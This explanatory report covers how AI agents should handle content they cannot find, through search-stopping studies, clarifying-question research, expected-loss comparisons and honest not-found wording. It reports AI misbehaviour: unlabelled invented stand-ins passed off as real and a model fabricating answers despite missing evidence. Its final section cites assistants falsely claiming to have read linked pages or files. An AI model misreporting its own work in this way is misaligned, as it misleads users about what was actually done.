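Agents often keep searching even when they recognise that the results are useless. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models factual questions and a search tool, then replaced the tool's results with unrelated paragraphs. The models labelled these useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven models stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 received five useless results in a row on 284 questions and chose to answer only one. When the team forced it to answer, it got 114 right from memory.

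Instructions helped only a little. Some models partly followed a written rule to stop after five useless results, and others ignored it. When told that they had eight actions, the smaller models mostly searched until the last one. Doubling the limit roughly doubled their searches without improving their answers. It worked more reliably to have the surrounding software remove the search tool after five useless results in a row. This raised success rates by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points in five models, averaged over tests in which the tool worked, failed or recovered. Developers can also train agents on deliberately broken tools.

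In that experiment, stopping the search meant answering from memory, which for an unknown album would produce a stand-in. A system that stops without resolving a reference should instead ask a clarifying question, report that it couldn't find the work, or provide a labelled stand-in. It should also do a minimum amount of searching first, because agents can stop too early. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a test called SeekBench in which trained search agents answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs.

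Counting useless results does not always reveal that an agent is repeating itself. The controller in *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026) lets a search continue while new documents keep appearing. When new documents stop appearing and the queries start to repeat, it redirects the agent if parts of the question remain uncovered, and ends the search once the agent has exhausted its options.

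Putting these findings together suggests the following rule for a work like Salt Harbour:

- Use the result if a text source identifies the work and a picture matches that description, with support from a second independent source or the artist's own site.
- Ask the user if two or more works fit everything in the request. More searching can't reveal which one the person has in mind.
- Report that the search failed if the agent has tried both text and image searches using every detail the user gave, the last five results were useless, and a reworded query brings up no new pages.

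A hard limit of about eight searches seems a sensible starting point. In Xie and colleagues' tests, the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini levelled off after about seven searches, and a large part of the gain came from the first. Both this figure and Zhang and colleagues' limit of five come from factual questions. Zhang and colleagues chose their limit for a tool that never recovered after more than three failures, so developers should adjust the numbers for their own search tools.

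Even a second failed search is weak evidence that the work is imaginary. If a differently worded search found a third of the 27 real albums that the first search missed in the earlier invented example, 18 of the 28 searches that still failed, nearly two in three, would be for real albums. It may also be worth searching again after a few days for a newly released album. The Savanna team tracked 50 newly announced items and found a correct image among the top eight search results for 68% of them within a day, 76% on the third day and 80% after a week.

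The agent should keep a record as it searches, so that the reply can be accurate about what it did. The record should include:

- the queries, the date and the tools it used;
- whether each tool returned an error or simply found nothing;
- any similar works it rejected, and why;
- the facts it established about the work, with their sources;
- where any reference picture came from.

Errors need a separate entry because a search that timed out gives no evidence about the album. When *Gen-Searcher*'s agent fails to finish, for example because a tool breaks, the system sends the user's original prompt to the generator. That is reasonable in a benchmark, but in a product the user would receive an unlabelled substitute unless the software reported the failure to the model that writes the reply.

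## Choosing between a stand-in, a question and a not-found reply

Suppose the search for Salt Harbour finds two candidates, the folk record and the techno EP, but the user may mean neither. Whether the model should draw a poster, ask a question or report that the search failed depends on how likely its best guess is to be right, how serious a mistake would be, and whether anyone is there to answer.

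### The case for each response

Sometimes the user wants the model to invent something. A novelist might ask for a poster for the album Salt Harbour without mentioning that the band exists only in the novel. A not-found reply would only tell the novelist what they already know. Stand-ins also work well as drafts. A rough picture takes seconds to make and can bring out information that a question would miss. Someone who struggles to describe an album sleeve from memory may see a drawing of a pier and reply at once that the real sleeve had a red boat.

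These are good reasons to draw something, but none justifies leaving off the label. Reading "I invented this style" takes the novelist a second, while someone who has never seen the sleeve needs that sentence to avoid printing the wrong picture. The system often can't tell which kind of user it has. Stand-ins also make less sense when the output is hard to check. A user can reject a poster at a glance, but would have to read a forty-page report to check an invented summary of it, which is what they were trying to avoid.

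A question can settle which of two albums the user means, and it is most useful before work that is slow or hard to undo. If a video takes twenty minutes to generate, it is worth asking first which film to imitate. But a question delays everyone, including users whose album the system would have guessed correctly. Some users can't answer because they heard the title from a friend and know nothing else about it. And if the request came from a scheduled job or another program, there may be nobody to read the question.

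A not-found reply is the safest response for someone who will rely on the output without checking it. It also alerts the user that the title may be wrong. Without that warning, a user who copied "Salt Harbour" from a chatbot might receive a poster, then ask for a biography of the band, and take both as evidence that a nonexistent album is real. But a not-found reply can also end a task that could have continued. Much of a concert poster, such as the date, venue and lettering, doesn't depend on the album sleeve. Failed searches often concern real works, too, so a system that stops at every one will turn away many people it could have helped after one more message.

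### Comparing expected costs

The expected loss of a response is its average loss over everything the user might have meant, weighted by probability. Suppose the system assigns a probability of 0.7 to the user meaning the folk record, 0.2 to the techno EP and 0.1 to neither. These probabilities and the losses below are invented, and one unit of loss is the inconvenience of answering one question.

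A poster based on the right album gets a penalty of 0. A poster based on the wrong album gets 10 if it has no label, because the user may print it before anyone notices, and 3 if it has one, because the user knows to check. A question gets 1, plus another 4 if neither album fits, because the user has answered and still has no poster. A not-found reply gets 4 whatever the user meant.

Let p be the probability that the best guess is right and n the probability that neither candidate is. The expected costs are then:

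- unlabelled stand-in: 10(1 − p)
- labelled stand-in: 3(1 − p)
- question: 1 + 4n
- not-found reply: 4

The second column of results below shows what happens if the two albums are closer together, at 0.5 and 0.4.

| Response | Probabilities 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | Probabilities 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled stand-in | 3 | 5 |
| Labelled stand-in | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Question | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Not-found reply | 4 | 4 |

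The labelled stand-in is better in the first case, and the question is better in the second. With n fixed at 0.1, the better choice changes when p is about 0.53. Near that point, the two options are almost equally good.

The label makes a bigger difference. At p = 0.7 it saves 2.1 on average, so the extra sentence is worth leaving out only if it would annoy the user more than two questions would. At p = 0.99 it saves only 0.07, so a system that is that sure can just mention in passing that it used the folk record.

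With these numbers, a not-found reply is never the best choice for a poster, because the penalty for a labelled stand-in is at most 3 even when the guess is certain to be wrong. This assumes that a wrong but labelled poster bothers the user less than no poster, which won't be true for everyone.

The system could also draw posters for both albums and let the user pick. If the second poster adds 0.5 to the expected loss, and the user still loses 3 in the 10% of cases where neither fits, the total is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8, which is lower than for any other response in either column. If the request were for a video and the second version added 5, the total would be 5.3, and asking a question would be much better.

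### A legal citation and an unattended agent

Suppose a lawyer drafting a court filing asks for the citation of "the harbour pilots case" (also fictitious). The system finds two decisions that might fit, with the same probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Even if the system labels its guess, a wrong citation may end up in the filing because the lawyer can lose the label when copying the text. If a wrong labelled guess has a loss of 60, the labelled stand-in has an expected loss of 18. The expected loss is still 1.4 for the question and 4 for the not-found reply, so the system should ask. Even if n were only 0.01, the guess would have to be more than 98% likely to be right to be the better choice.

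The not-found reply is better than the question once n is above 0.75. That could happen if, for example, the lawyer got the name of the case from a chatbot and both decisions are poor matches. At n = 0.8, the question has an expected loss of 4.2, slightly more than the not-found reply's 4. This question only offers a choice between two candidates. A question that asked for the court and the year could help even if neither was right.

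An agent that works overnight for a record shop can't ask anyone. For the poster, its options are a labelled stand-in at 0.9 or a not-found reply at 4, so it should draw the poster. But a label helps only if someone reads it. If r is the probability that someone does, the guess costs:

(1 − p)(10 − 7r)

When the posters go straight to the printer, r is 0. At p = 0.7, guessing then has an expected loss of 3, which is less than the 4 for skipping the poster. At p = 0.5, the expected loss of guessing rises to 5, so the agent should skip the poster and list the title as unresolved. If someone checks the night's work before printing, guessing at p = 0.5 becomes the better choice once r exceeds about 0.29.

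An unattended agent preparing the court filing should leave the citation blank, mark the gap and finish the rest of the document. A guess has an expected loss of 18, compared with 4 for the blank, and would be the better choice only if p were above about 0.93. The agent can also ask about the citation in the message that the lawyer reads in the morning.

### What the comparison leaves out

All the losses counted so far fall on the user, but a wrong citation also takes up the time of the court and the other side. A poster in an invented style misrepresents the real band, and if someone posts it online, later image searches may return it as evidence of what the sleeve looks like. The people affected are not in the conversation and can't correct the mistake. A developer could account for this by assigning a greater loss to a wrong output. In the first case, adding 2 to the loss for a wrong labelled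 poster raises the stand-in's expected loss from 0.9 to 1.5, so asking the question becomes the better choice. Any such figure is a judgement about how much other people's interests should count.

The comparison also assumes that the system's probabilities are accurate. For the poster, an error does little harm. If the system estimates p at 0.7 when it is really 0.5, it draws the labelled stand-in at an expected loss of 1.5, compared with 1.4 for a question. For the citation, a system that estimates p at 0.99 when it is really 0.8 calculates an expected loss of 0.6 when the true figure is 12. Internal signals are poor at detecting one mistaken detail in an otherwise plausible request, so a system's own confidence is a weak basis for guessing at citations.

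How a system handles one request also affects later ones. Someone who discovers one unlabelled invention may have to recheck everything else the system made for them. Users will probably stop reading questions and warnings that come with every poster, which lowers r for the warnings that matter. Measured user preferences could replace some of the invented costs, but users may not notice that they are gradually paying less attention, and they have little reason to report harm to the band.

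### What developers' rules require

The 2025 *Model Spec* contained much the same comparison in words. OpenAI told the assistant to "weigh the cost of incorrect assumptions against the inconvenience of asking the user". The assistant was to try the available context and outside sources first and ask only if the uncertainty remained. It was to attempt the task and mention what information would improve the result, unless the task was too unclear or the consequences of a wrong assumption were too serious.

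In one example from that version, a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester. The assistant should assume Rochester, New York, and mention the assumption. Asking which Rochester the user means counts as a violation. In another example, a user asks who is on the roster of "the giants", which could be any of three teams in baseball and American football. The assistant should ask which team the user means or cover all three. It may pick the San Francisco Giants only if it has context to go on, such as a stored note that the user is a fan. The two examples plausibly differ because one Rochester stands out as the likely meaning while the three teams are more evenly matched, as with the two columns of the table, but OpenAI gives no probabilities.

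Two other OpenAI examples bear more directly on missing content. In the first, a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The assistant should ask for the name of the medicine. Guessing ibuprofen is a violation, and so is replying only "I can't answer that", even though it is true. By OpenAI's standard, then, a bare not-found reply fails when the user could easily supply what is missing. In the second, a developer asks for some code to be translated and wants only the code in return. The assistant should assume an environment and state that assumption in a code comment rather than ask where the code will run. An unattended agent could similarly label a stand-in inside the file it produces, so that the label stays with the file.

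OpenAI also ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

This ranking places no answer above a hedged wrong one, whereas in the poster example a wrong but labelled picture (a penalty of 3) is better than a not-found reply (4). The ranking suits citations and other facts better than drafts. It also can't settle a choice under uncertainty, because it doesn't show how much worse one outcome is than another. For example, whether a 70% chance of the second outcome justifies a 30% chance of the fourth depends on how much worse the fourth is.

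The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec is firmer against undisclosed guesses. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, reports that when something is unclear or sensitive, or an action would be costly, the model should disclose its assumption or ask. One example is an agent that pays invoices automatically but checks with the user first if the bank details have changed. For an ambiguous album title, this rules out an unlabelled stand-in but doesn't settle whether the model should disclose its assumption or ask.

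The new version also covers evidence from earlier conversations. According to Cornelißen, the model should weigh how useful this context is against the risk that it is outdated or misread, and should keep what the user said separate from what the model inferred. A chat about folk music last spring is some reason to favour the folk record, but the reply should not thank the user for choosing it if they never did.

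Mowshowitz argues that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The invoice example seems open to that criticism, since few people would want an agent to send money to a changed account without checking. It also doesn't help with the case of two albums at 0.5 and 0.4.

Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have, mostly sets out factors and priorities for Claude to weigh. Anthropic hopes Claude will understand its situation well enough to work out for itself any rules the company might have written. In its announcement, Anthropic says the document offers advice on difficult trade-offs, such as the one between honesty and compassion. Mowshowitz contrasts this emphasis on character with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the October update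 may have widened the difference. A model with good judgement would probably do better with the novelist than one following a fixed rule about unknown titles. But rules are easier to test, because anyone can check whether an agent asked about the changed bank details.

Published rules are also only weak evidence of what a product does. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the updated document.

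### Whether an unlabelled stand-in is deceptive

Deception is usually defined as deliberately causing someone to believe something false. An image generator that draws a pier because it was trained to always draw something has no such purpose, so by this definition an unlabelled stand-in is a mistake. OpenAI's 2025 definition of misleading the user also refers to intent, covering "intentionally untrue statements" and "deliberately withholding information" that would materially change the user's understanding.

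Against this, one can argue that the picture answers a request. If someone asks for a poster in the style of Salt Harbour and receives one without comment, they will reasonably assume it is in that style. This false belief is as predictable as if the system had stated it in writing, and it harms them just as much, whatever happened inside the system.

Whether "deception" is the right word depends on what information the system had. If no part of the system detected that the album was unfamiliar, the word is wrong and could lead developers to fix the wrong problem. They need a better way to detect gaps. But if the search log shows no match, and the language model that writes the reply receives the log but omits that result, OpenAI's definition seems to fit, even if nothing in the system resembles a human intention.

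The hardest cases lie between these. For example, Pramono and colleagues probed a model that made up answers despite an internal signal that evidence was missing. This looks more like an oversight than concealment, because the signal doesn't show that the model could have used that information in its reply.

The companies that build these products have intentions. A developer that knows its generator returns polished pictures for titles it has never encountered, and sells it without a warning, can't claim that users' mistakes were unforeseeable. Such a developer is probably negligent rather than deceptive, unless it left out the warning to make the product look more capable.

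The duty to label a stand-in doesn't depend on an intent to mislead. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec asked the assistant to be forthright about its knowledge, confidence and actions, especially where a reasonable user might find something surprising or consequential. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the new version's honesty value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A system can breach either standard without meaning to mislead, and inventing a style for a real album breaches both if the system had any sign that it was guessing.

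Creative work is a narrow exception. In one of OpenAI's 2025 examples, a user writing a satirical article asks for made-up government statistics, and the assistant provides one. OpenAI allows this because the user has no reasonable expectation of truth. Even so, the approved reply refers to the figures as fictional. Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, allows a similar exception for what Anthropic calls "performative assertions", such as playing devil's advocate or another character. Both exceptions rest on a shared understanding that the words may be false.

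A user who asks for a poster "in the style of Salt Harbour" expects the system to invent the composition but get the style right. Similarly, a reader who asks for fan fiction about a minor character from an obscure series wants a new plot but the character's real history. If the prompt had been "invent an album called Salt Harbour and design its poster", there would be no existing style to get wrong and no need for a label. When the system can't tell which kind of request it has, it can add a one-sentence label to the reply and leave the artwork unchanged.

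The 2025 version also let context alone override the guideline on asking questions and stating assumptions, but required an explicit instruction to override the rule against lying. Mowshowitz reports that this distinction still holds in the new version. A user who writes "just something quick for the fridge" has therefore given the system a reason to skip the question, but not to hide a failed search. "Make it up if you can't find it, and don't bother telling me" is explicit permission, but it covers only the user who gave it. Someone else may still see the poster and take it for the band's own work.

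## Asking the user which work is meant

If a search finds several albums called Salt Harbour and the system decides to ask which one the user means, it can list the works the user might mean, estimate how likely each one is, and look for the question whose answer would best distinguish them. This is more useful than asking "Can you tell me more?", which leaves the user to work out what information the system needs.

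### Choosing a question by information gain

Suppose the list contains the folk record, the techno EP, the film soundtrack and the 1991 cassette. The system can use popularity to estimate how likely the user is to mean each one. It can then multiply each estimate by how well the album fits the rest of the request, and rescale the results to add up to 1. A request for a club-night poster would raise the techno EP's probability. Suppose the final probabilities, invented here, are 0.4 for the folk record, 0.3 for the techno EP, 0.2 for the soundtrack and 0.1 for the cassette. A real system should also reserve some probability for albums that aren't on the list.

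The entropy formula used earlier for repeated answers also measures the uncertainty in this list. Using base-2 logarithms instead of natural logarithms gives the entropy in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and this list has 1.85 bits. A question's information gain is the entropy before the question minus the average entropy after the answer.

Suppose the folk record and the cassette have singing, and the other two albums are instrumental. Asking "Does it have singing?" splits the probability evenly. If the answer is yes, the folk record has a probability of 0.8 and the cassette 0.2, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty. If it is no, the techno EP has 0.6 and the soundtrack 0.4, which leaves 0.97 bits. The answer therefore reduces the uncertainty from 1.85 bits to an average of 0.85, a gain of 1 bit, which is the most any yes-or-no question can provide. Asking "Is it the 1991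 cassette?" gains only 0.47 bits, because nine times in ten the answer is no and three albums remain.

| Question | Information gain (bits) | Chance of then drawing the right album |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.4 |
| "Is it the 1991 cassette?" | 0.47 | 0.5 |
| "Is it the folk record?" | 0.97 | 0.7 |
| "Does it have singing?" | 1.00 | 0.7 |
| "Which of these four is it?" | 1.85 | 1.0 |

For a list this short, a menu is the obvious choice, as long as it includes "something else". Questions that split the list in half are more useful when there are dozens of candidates. Asking "Who is the artist?" would also identify the album, including one the search missed, but only if the user knows the answer. If a share q of users know it, the gain is 1.85q. Assuming everyone can answer the question about singing, asking for the artist gains more only if over about 54% of users know who it is.

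Information gain counts all uncertainty equally, even when it makes no difference to the output. If the folk record and the cassette had the same cover art, a question that separated them would gain information without changing the poster. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, instead define the value of a question by its effect on the result:

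V = E[best expected outcome after the answer] − best expected outcome now

E is the average over the answers the user might give. If the right album counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the last column of the table gives the expected outcomes. The question about singing is worth 0.7 − 0.4, or 0.3. "Is it the folk record?" yields slightly less information but is also worth 0.3.

### Image systems that ask before drawing

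*T2I-Copilot* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of three language-model agents. The first reads the prompt and lists anything ambiguous, with a reason and one or more questions for each item. In "The Mustang thundered across the open plain", for example, the Mustang could be a horse or a car. The system then either asks the user these questions or has the language model answer them. When a prompt about cupcakes on a plate didn't specify the type of plate, the system assumed a simple white ceramic one. The second agent chooses between a generator and an editing model and writes the final prompt. The third scores the picture and requests up to three new attempts if the score is too low.

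On a benchmark of 1,600 prompts, the full system scored 0.813 for how well its pictures matched the prompts, compared with 0.755 without the agent that looks for ambiguities. But both scores come from the automatic mode, in which nobody answered questions. The score rose to 0.839 when people gave feedback on the finished pictures, which shows the value of feedback after drawing but doesn't test questions asked beforehand. The measure also can't detect a wrong assumption, because a picture of a car matches the Mustang prompt even if the user wanted a horse.

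For an unfamiliar album, the automatic mode would invent a style. But the list records that the style was an assumption, so a product could show that entry to the user as a label. *SIDiffAgent* (2026) uses a similar list, which gives a reason and a "creative fill" for each ambiguous term.

An earlier system, described in *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (Hahn, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), uses a language model to turn each prompt into a belief graph. The graph lists the things that might appear in the picture, their attributes and their relationships, with a probability and an importance score for each entry. For a prompt about a homemade breakfast on a wooden table, the graph might give a 35% chance that the user wants a fork in the picture and a 9% chance that the food is American.

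The team compared three ways of choosing questions. One agent multiplied each entry's entropy by its importance and asked about the entry with the highest score, usually as a multiple-choice question. Another gave the belief graph and the conversation to a language model, which wrote the question. The third gave the language model only the conversation and some principles, such as avoiding repetition and keeping questions easy to answer. After each answer, the agent updated the prompt.

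In the tests, a simulated user with a detailed description of a hidden target image answered 15 questions. On 30 scenes chosen to represent designers' work, pictures scored 0.353 for matching the target's description without questions, 0.685 with the entropy formula, 0.855 with the belief graph and 0.955 with principles alone. The four conditions ranked in the same order on two larger sets of images.

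The formula's poor result doesn't discredit information gain, because the language model supplied the probabilities and some were plainly wrong. In one conversation, the agent asked whether there was a cake, although the prompt had mentioned one. The agent that was given only the principles also asked broader questions, such as "What else is present in the image?" These draw out more information but take more effort to answer, which doesn't tire a simulated user as it might a real one.

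Most of these questions help the system describe a work rather than identify it. That could still help with the 1991 cassette. A user who owns it could answer questions about the boat, colours and lettering until the system had a fair description of the sleeve, although a photo would be quicker.

Someone who can't name the artist may still recognise the sleeve, so it can help to show the possible answers as pictures, as the system in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026) does. For a hiking club's app icon, it might ask what the main element should be and offer images of mountains, boots, backpacks and trails, along with an "Other" option. It chooses each question to reduce its uncertainty about the user's intention as much as possible. In a study of 128 people working on their own tasks, participants rated the results 19.8% closer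 to what they wanted than those from handwritten prompts, with no increase in workload. For Salt Harbour, the system could show the sleeves it found.

### Training on simulated later turns

Language models often don't ask for clarification when they should. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) suggests that this is partly because of how models are usually trained. Developers ask people to choose between two possible replies, then train the model towards the chosen one. A complete answer based on a guess looks better to these raters than a question, because they don't see what the question would have led to.

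Their alternative is to play out the next turns of the conversation. They took factual questions to which different people had given different answers, and treated each answer as the one that a particular simulated user wanted. For each possible clarifying question:

1. Each simulated user answers the question according to what they want.
2. The model gives each user a final answer.
3. The question's score is the share of users who get the answer they wanted.

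The team scored direct answers the same way and let them win ties, so that the model wouldn't learn to ask needless questions. They then trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring replies.

They tested three small open models on 1,960 questions and used F1 to score the final answers against the ones users wanted. Llama 3 8B scored 24.8 when it answered directly, 31.5 after learning to ask from examples, and 36.5 after the training on simulated turns. With a conventional reward model, which rated only the clarifying question, it scored 30.9. The other two models also did best with simulated turns. A version of Llama 3 that could choose whether to ask sought clarification on 57% of questions and scored 29.1.

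Some of this gain probably doesn't come from resolving ambiguity, because asking also raised Llama 3's score from 31.2 to 42.9 on questions with only one correct answer. The simulated user had access to the answer it was supposed to want. The team rejected replies that contained that answer word for word, but the remaining replies may still have included hints. A real user who is looking for an answer can't give such hints, but someone who owns Salt Harbour can, so the results may carry over better to requests about a work the user knows.

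Later work extended this training to longer conversations. UserRL trained assistants with simulated users on tasks such as travel planning and puzzles, but M R and colleagues point out that its preliminary study with real users had only five participants.

In their own, larger study, they took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details, and rewrote the rest as a short request. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, questioned a simulated user about the picture, and its reward was the share of hidden details that appeared in its final description. When it could ask one question per hidden detail, training raised this share from 27.7% to 78.2%. Training didn't help when the model couldn't ask anything (13.6%, compared with 14.8% for the original model), so the gain came from better questions.

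The team then had 76 people try to recreate photographs over 456 rounds. Participants could look at the photo throughout, like someone who has the album at home, and could stop answering whenever they liked. With the trained model, they answered an average of 2.81 questions per round, compared with 4.90 with the original, and their pictures ended up closer to the photos. Rounds were also shorter, at 440 seconds instead of 534, even though longer questions and answers raised the number of words exchanged per round from 195 to 267. Answering the trained model's questions improved the pictures only slightly, raising their similarity to the photo by 0.016 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.0085 for the original model.

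The model was worse at deciding when to stop asking questions. In the simulations, trained models that could choose how many questions to ask recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer of the hidden details than models that had to ask one question per hidden detail. Training with simulated users who lost patience didn't clearly help.

In *ProactGen* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a video generator first makes a rough draft, using 8 processing steps instead of 20. A vision-language model looks at the draft, asks the user up to five questions and adds the answers to the prompt. In training, this model was rewarded for how closely the final video matched a hidden target. In one example, the draft showed a man holding a single microphone. The user answered that they wanted several microphones held towards him, which changed the video from a monologue to an interview.

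On 500 videos, again with a simulated user, one round of questions raised similarity to the target from 0.658 to 0.678. An adapted version of Hahn and colleagues' agent reached 0.668 after 15 questions. The draft helped only after training. Without training, the model did slightly worse with the draft than without it, partly because it asked about flaws in the draft instead of missing information. One round took about 16 seconds, including the time the simulated user took to answer, compared with 7 for generating the video directly. A real person would take much longer to answer, so the draft would account for only a small part of the wait.

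### Showing several readings or stating an assumption

The system could also draw posters for the two most likely albums and let the user pick. With the probabilities above, the right album would be among them 70% of the time, the same success rate as asking about singing and then guessing. Three posters would raise this to 90%. The system could also ask about singing first and then draw a poster for each remaining album. If the list is complete, two posters are always enough.

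Text is harder to compare at a glance, but several short answers can fit in one reply. Zhang, Knox and Choi suggest giving several answers when a question has only a few possible meanings. They also tested a similar method, sampling several answers from the model without asking the user anything. On ambiguous questions, this raised Llama 3's score only from 19.2 to 20.2, while asking raised it to 31.7. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the simulated users may have given hints and the model wasn't trying to answer each meaning separately. Still, it suggests that repeated sampling is a poor substitute for listing the meanings first.

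Proceeding on a stated assumption is similar to asking a yes-or-no question. If the model sends a poster with the sentence "I used the folk record", the user can correct it just as they could if it had asked "Is it the folk record?" The model gains the same 0.97 bits if everyone who meant another album replies. The 40% who did mean the folk record already have their poster, but silence is hard to interpret because the user may be satisfied, may not have read the sentence or may have given up. As in the earlier comparison, proceeding on an assumption makes more sense when the guess is more likely to be right.

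Assumptions can't supply details that only the user knows. In the ProactGen experiments, four rounds of automatic rewriting, which can only guess at such details, reached a similarity of 0.669 in 55 seconds. One round of questions to the user reached 0.678 in less than a third of that time.

### When questions fail

A rule that makes the model ask every time would catch more gaps, but it would also produce many needless questions. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, gave six models about 650 pictures with instructions that had a hidden flaw, such as a missing object or a reference that fitted several objects. When OpenAI's o3 could choose between asking and answering, it asked in only 13.76% of cases, though 94.62% of its questions addressed the flaw when it had to ask. Every item in the test was flawed, so no question could count as needless. If 5 in 100 requests refer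 to missing content, as in the earlier example, a system that always asks will ask 95 needless questions for every 5 that might help.

Reducing needless questions can also remove useful ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) compares GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2 on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with its own scoring criteria. GPT-5.4 sought much less context from users. Its replies were more precise as a result when it had enough information, but it was worse at seeking context when information might be missing. Its overall score barely changed, from 63.3% to 62.6%, and its score on the criteria that doctors broadly agreed on rose from 94.5% to 96.6%. A developer who looked only at these totals would have missed the problem. Health questions are quite different from requests for posters, and GPT-5.4 is no longer new, but the same trade-off is likely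 wherever developers train a model to interrupt less.

Users can't answer some reasonable questions. In the ProactGen tests, even a simulated user with the target video sometimes had to reply "unknown". A "not sure" option lets the user avoid guessing. If the user chooses it, the system should stop trying to identify the album and ask what the poster should look like, or offer a labelled stand-in.

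A clear answer can also be useless if the system can't retrieve the work it identifies. Suppose the user replies that it's the 1991 cassette, but neither the model nor the search can supply its sleeve. The table above assumed that the system could draw any of the four albums once it knew which one the user meant. Without the cassette's sleeve, asking "Is it the 1991 cassette?" still gains 0.47 bits, but its value for the poster falls from 0.1 to 0. If the user says yes, the system has nothing to draw from, and if the user says no, the folk record is still the best guess.

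Training on simulated later turns should discourage questions whose replies the model can't use, because a question scores well only if the final answer improves. Zhang, Knox and Choi found some evidence of this when they compared their Llama 2 model with a version in which a separate classifier decided when to ask. The classifier agreed with people more often about which questions were ambiguous (59.0% compared with 53.7%), but its final answers were slightly worse (an F1 of 23.9 compared with 24.3). They conclude that their model avoided asking about some ambiguous questions when it couldn't have used the reply, though the difference in F1 is small. The ProactGen team found a further problem with generators, which sometimes didn't follow the user's answer even when it was correct.

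Before it asks, a system that can search can look for a usable picture of each album on its list. If it finds covers for only three of four albums, it can show those three and add, "If you mean the 1991 cassette, could you send a photo of the cover? I couldn't find one."

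## Writing a not-found reply and labelling a stand-in

Suppose the user does mean the 1991 cassette but has no photo of it. The system now has to explain that it couldn't find the cover, and the wording affects whether the user can do anything about it. A useful not-found reply covers four things:

- what is missing, described precisely enough that the user could look for it;
- what the system tried, including any tool that failed;
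- what the system can and can't conclude from that;
- what the user could supply that the system is able to accept.

All of this can fit in three or four short sentences, as the better replies below show.

| Problem | Poor reply | Better reply |
|---|---|---|
| The system can't find the album | "There is no album called Salt Harbour." | "I searched the web for text and pictures and found no album called Salt Harbour. It may still exist, because many small releases never go online. If you have a copy, a photo of the cover is all I need." |
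| The upload failed | "Sorry, I can't help with that image." | "No image arrived with your message, so I haven't started the poster. I can't tell whether the upload failed or the file wasn't attached. Please try again, or describe the cover." |
| The link to a review is dead | "The review praises the album's sparse arrangements." | "The link gave a 'page not found' error, so I haven't read the review. It may have moved to another address. If you have a copy, please paste the text here." |

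OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises developers not to let a model automatically turn absence of evidence into a factual "no", as the poor reply about the album does. The guide also suggests having the model ask for the smallest missing piece of information, which here is a photo of the cover.

The final reply should include these details even if the system mentioned them while it was working. OpenAI's current advice to developers, *Using GPT-6.2*, recommends a self-contained final answer because the display collapses earlier progress updates. A user might never see an update saying that an image search timed out.

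### Types of abstention wording

Wen and colleagues list five ways in which a model can express abstention. It can:

- reply that it cannot assist;
- reject the request's premise;
- give several perspectives without preferring one;
- answer cautiously, with a disclaimer about a risk;
- decline to give a concrete answer because it lacks knowledge or certainty.

When a system doesn't know an album, the natural reply is to say so, but "I don't know" alone doesn't tell the user what to do next. "I can't assist with that" sounds like a refusal. Rejecting the premise suits only cases like the missing lighthouse, where the system can check the sleeve. Giving several perspectives mainly suits questions of opinion, but a similar reply works when three albums share a title and the system lists them all.

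A cautious answer with a disclaimer resembles a labelled stand-in, but the disclaimer needs to identify what the system made up. In a workplace survey, *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 14 of nearly 1,000 respondents objected to colleagues who sent unreviewed AI output with only a warning to check it. One compared this to "subcontracting the work". The group was small and was complaining about people rather than chatbots, but a user could make the same complaint about an AI-generated poster. A label such as "I invented the pier and the colours" identifies the details to check, so the user doesn't have to check everything, as they would with "AI-generated, please verify". A vague "I'm not sure, but..." doesn't identify those details either, and it lowers people's confidence in the system.

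Wen and colleagues also argue that abstention should lead to a further step, such as a question or another search, instead of ending the conversation. Developers can ask for this in the prompt or train a model to explain what is missing, as with Abstain-R1.

### Replies that imply the system read something

The invented review in the table has many real counterparts. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Alves and colleagues (2025) studied Python programming chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The assistant couldn't access the web, receive files or run code. Language models flagged likely misunderstandings among 11,429 conversations, and the researchers checked these by hand. In 450 conversations, the user's request required an ability the assistant lacked. The most common, in 221 of them, was reading a web page or other online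 source.

One user sent a link to documentation, and the assistant replied with "key points from the linked website" that described a different method. In another conversation, it reported its findings "after reviewing" a file on GitHub.

The researchers identified five kinds of reply, which could occur together:

- an explicit refusal;
- an answer with qualifications;
- a switch to a different task, such as writing a program that would draw the requested picture;
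- a false claim to have done the task;
- an attempt that mentioned no limitation.

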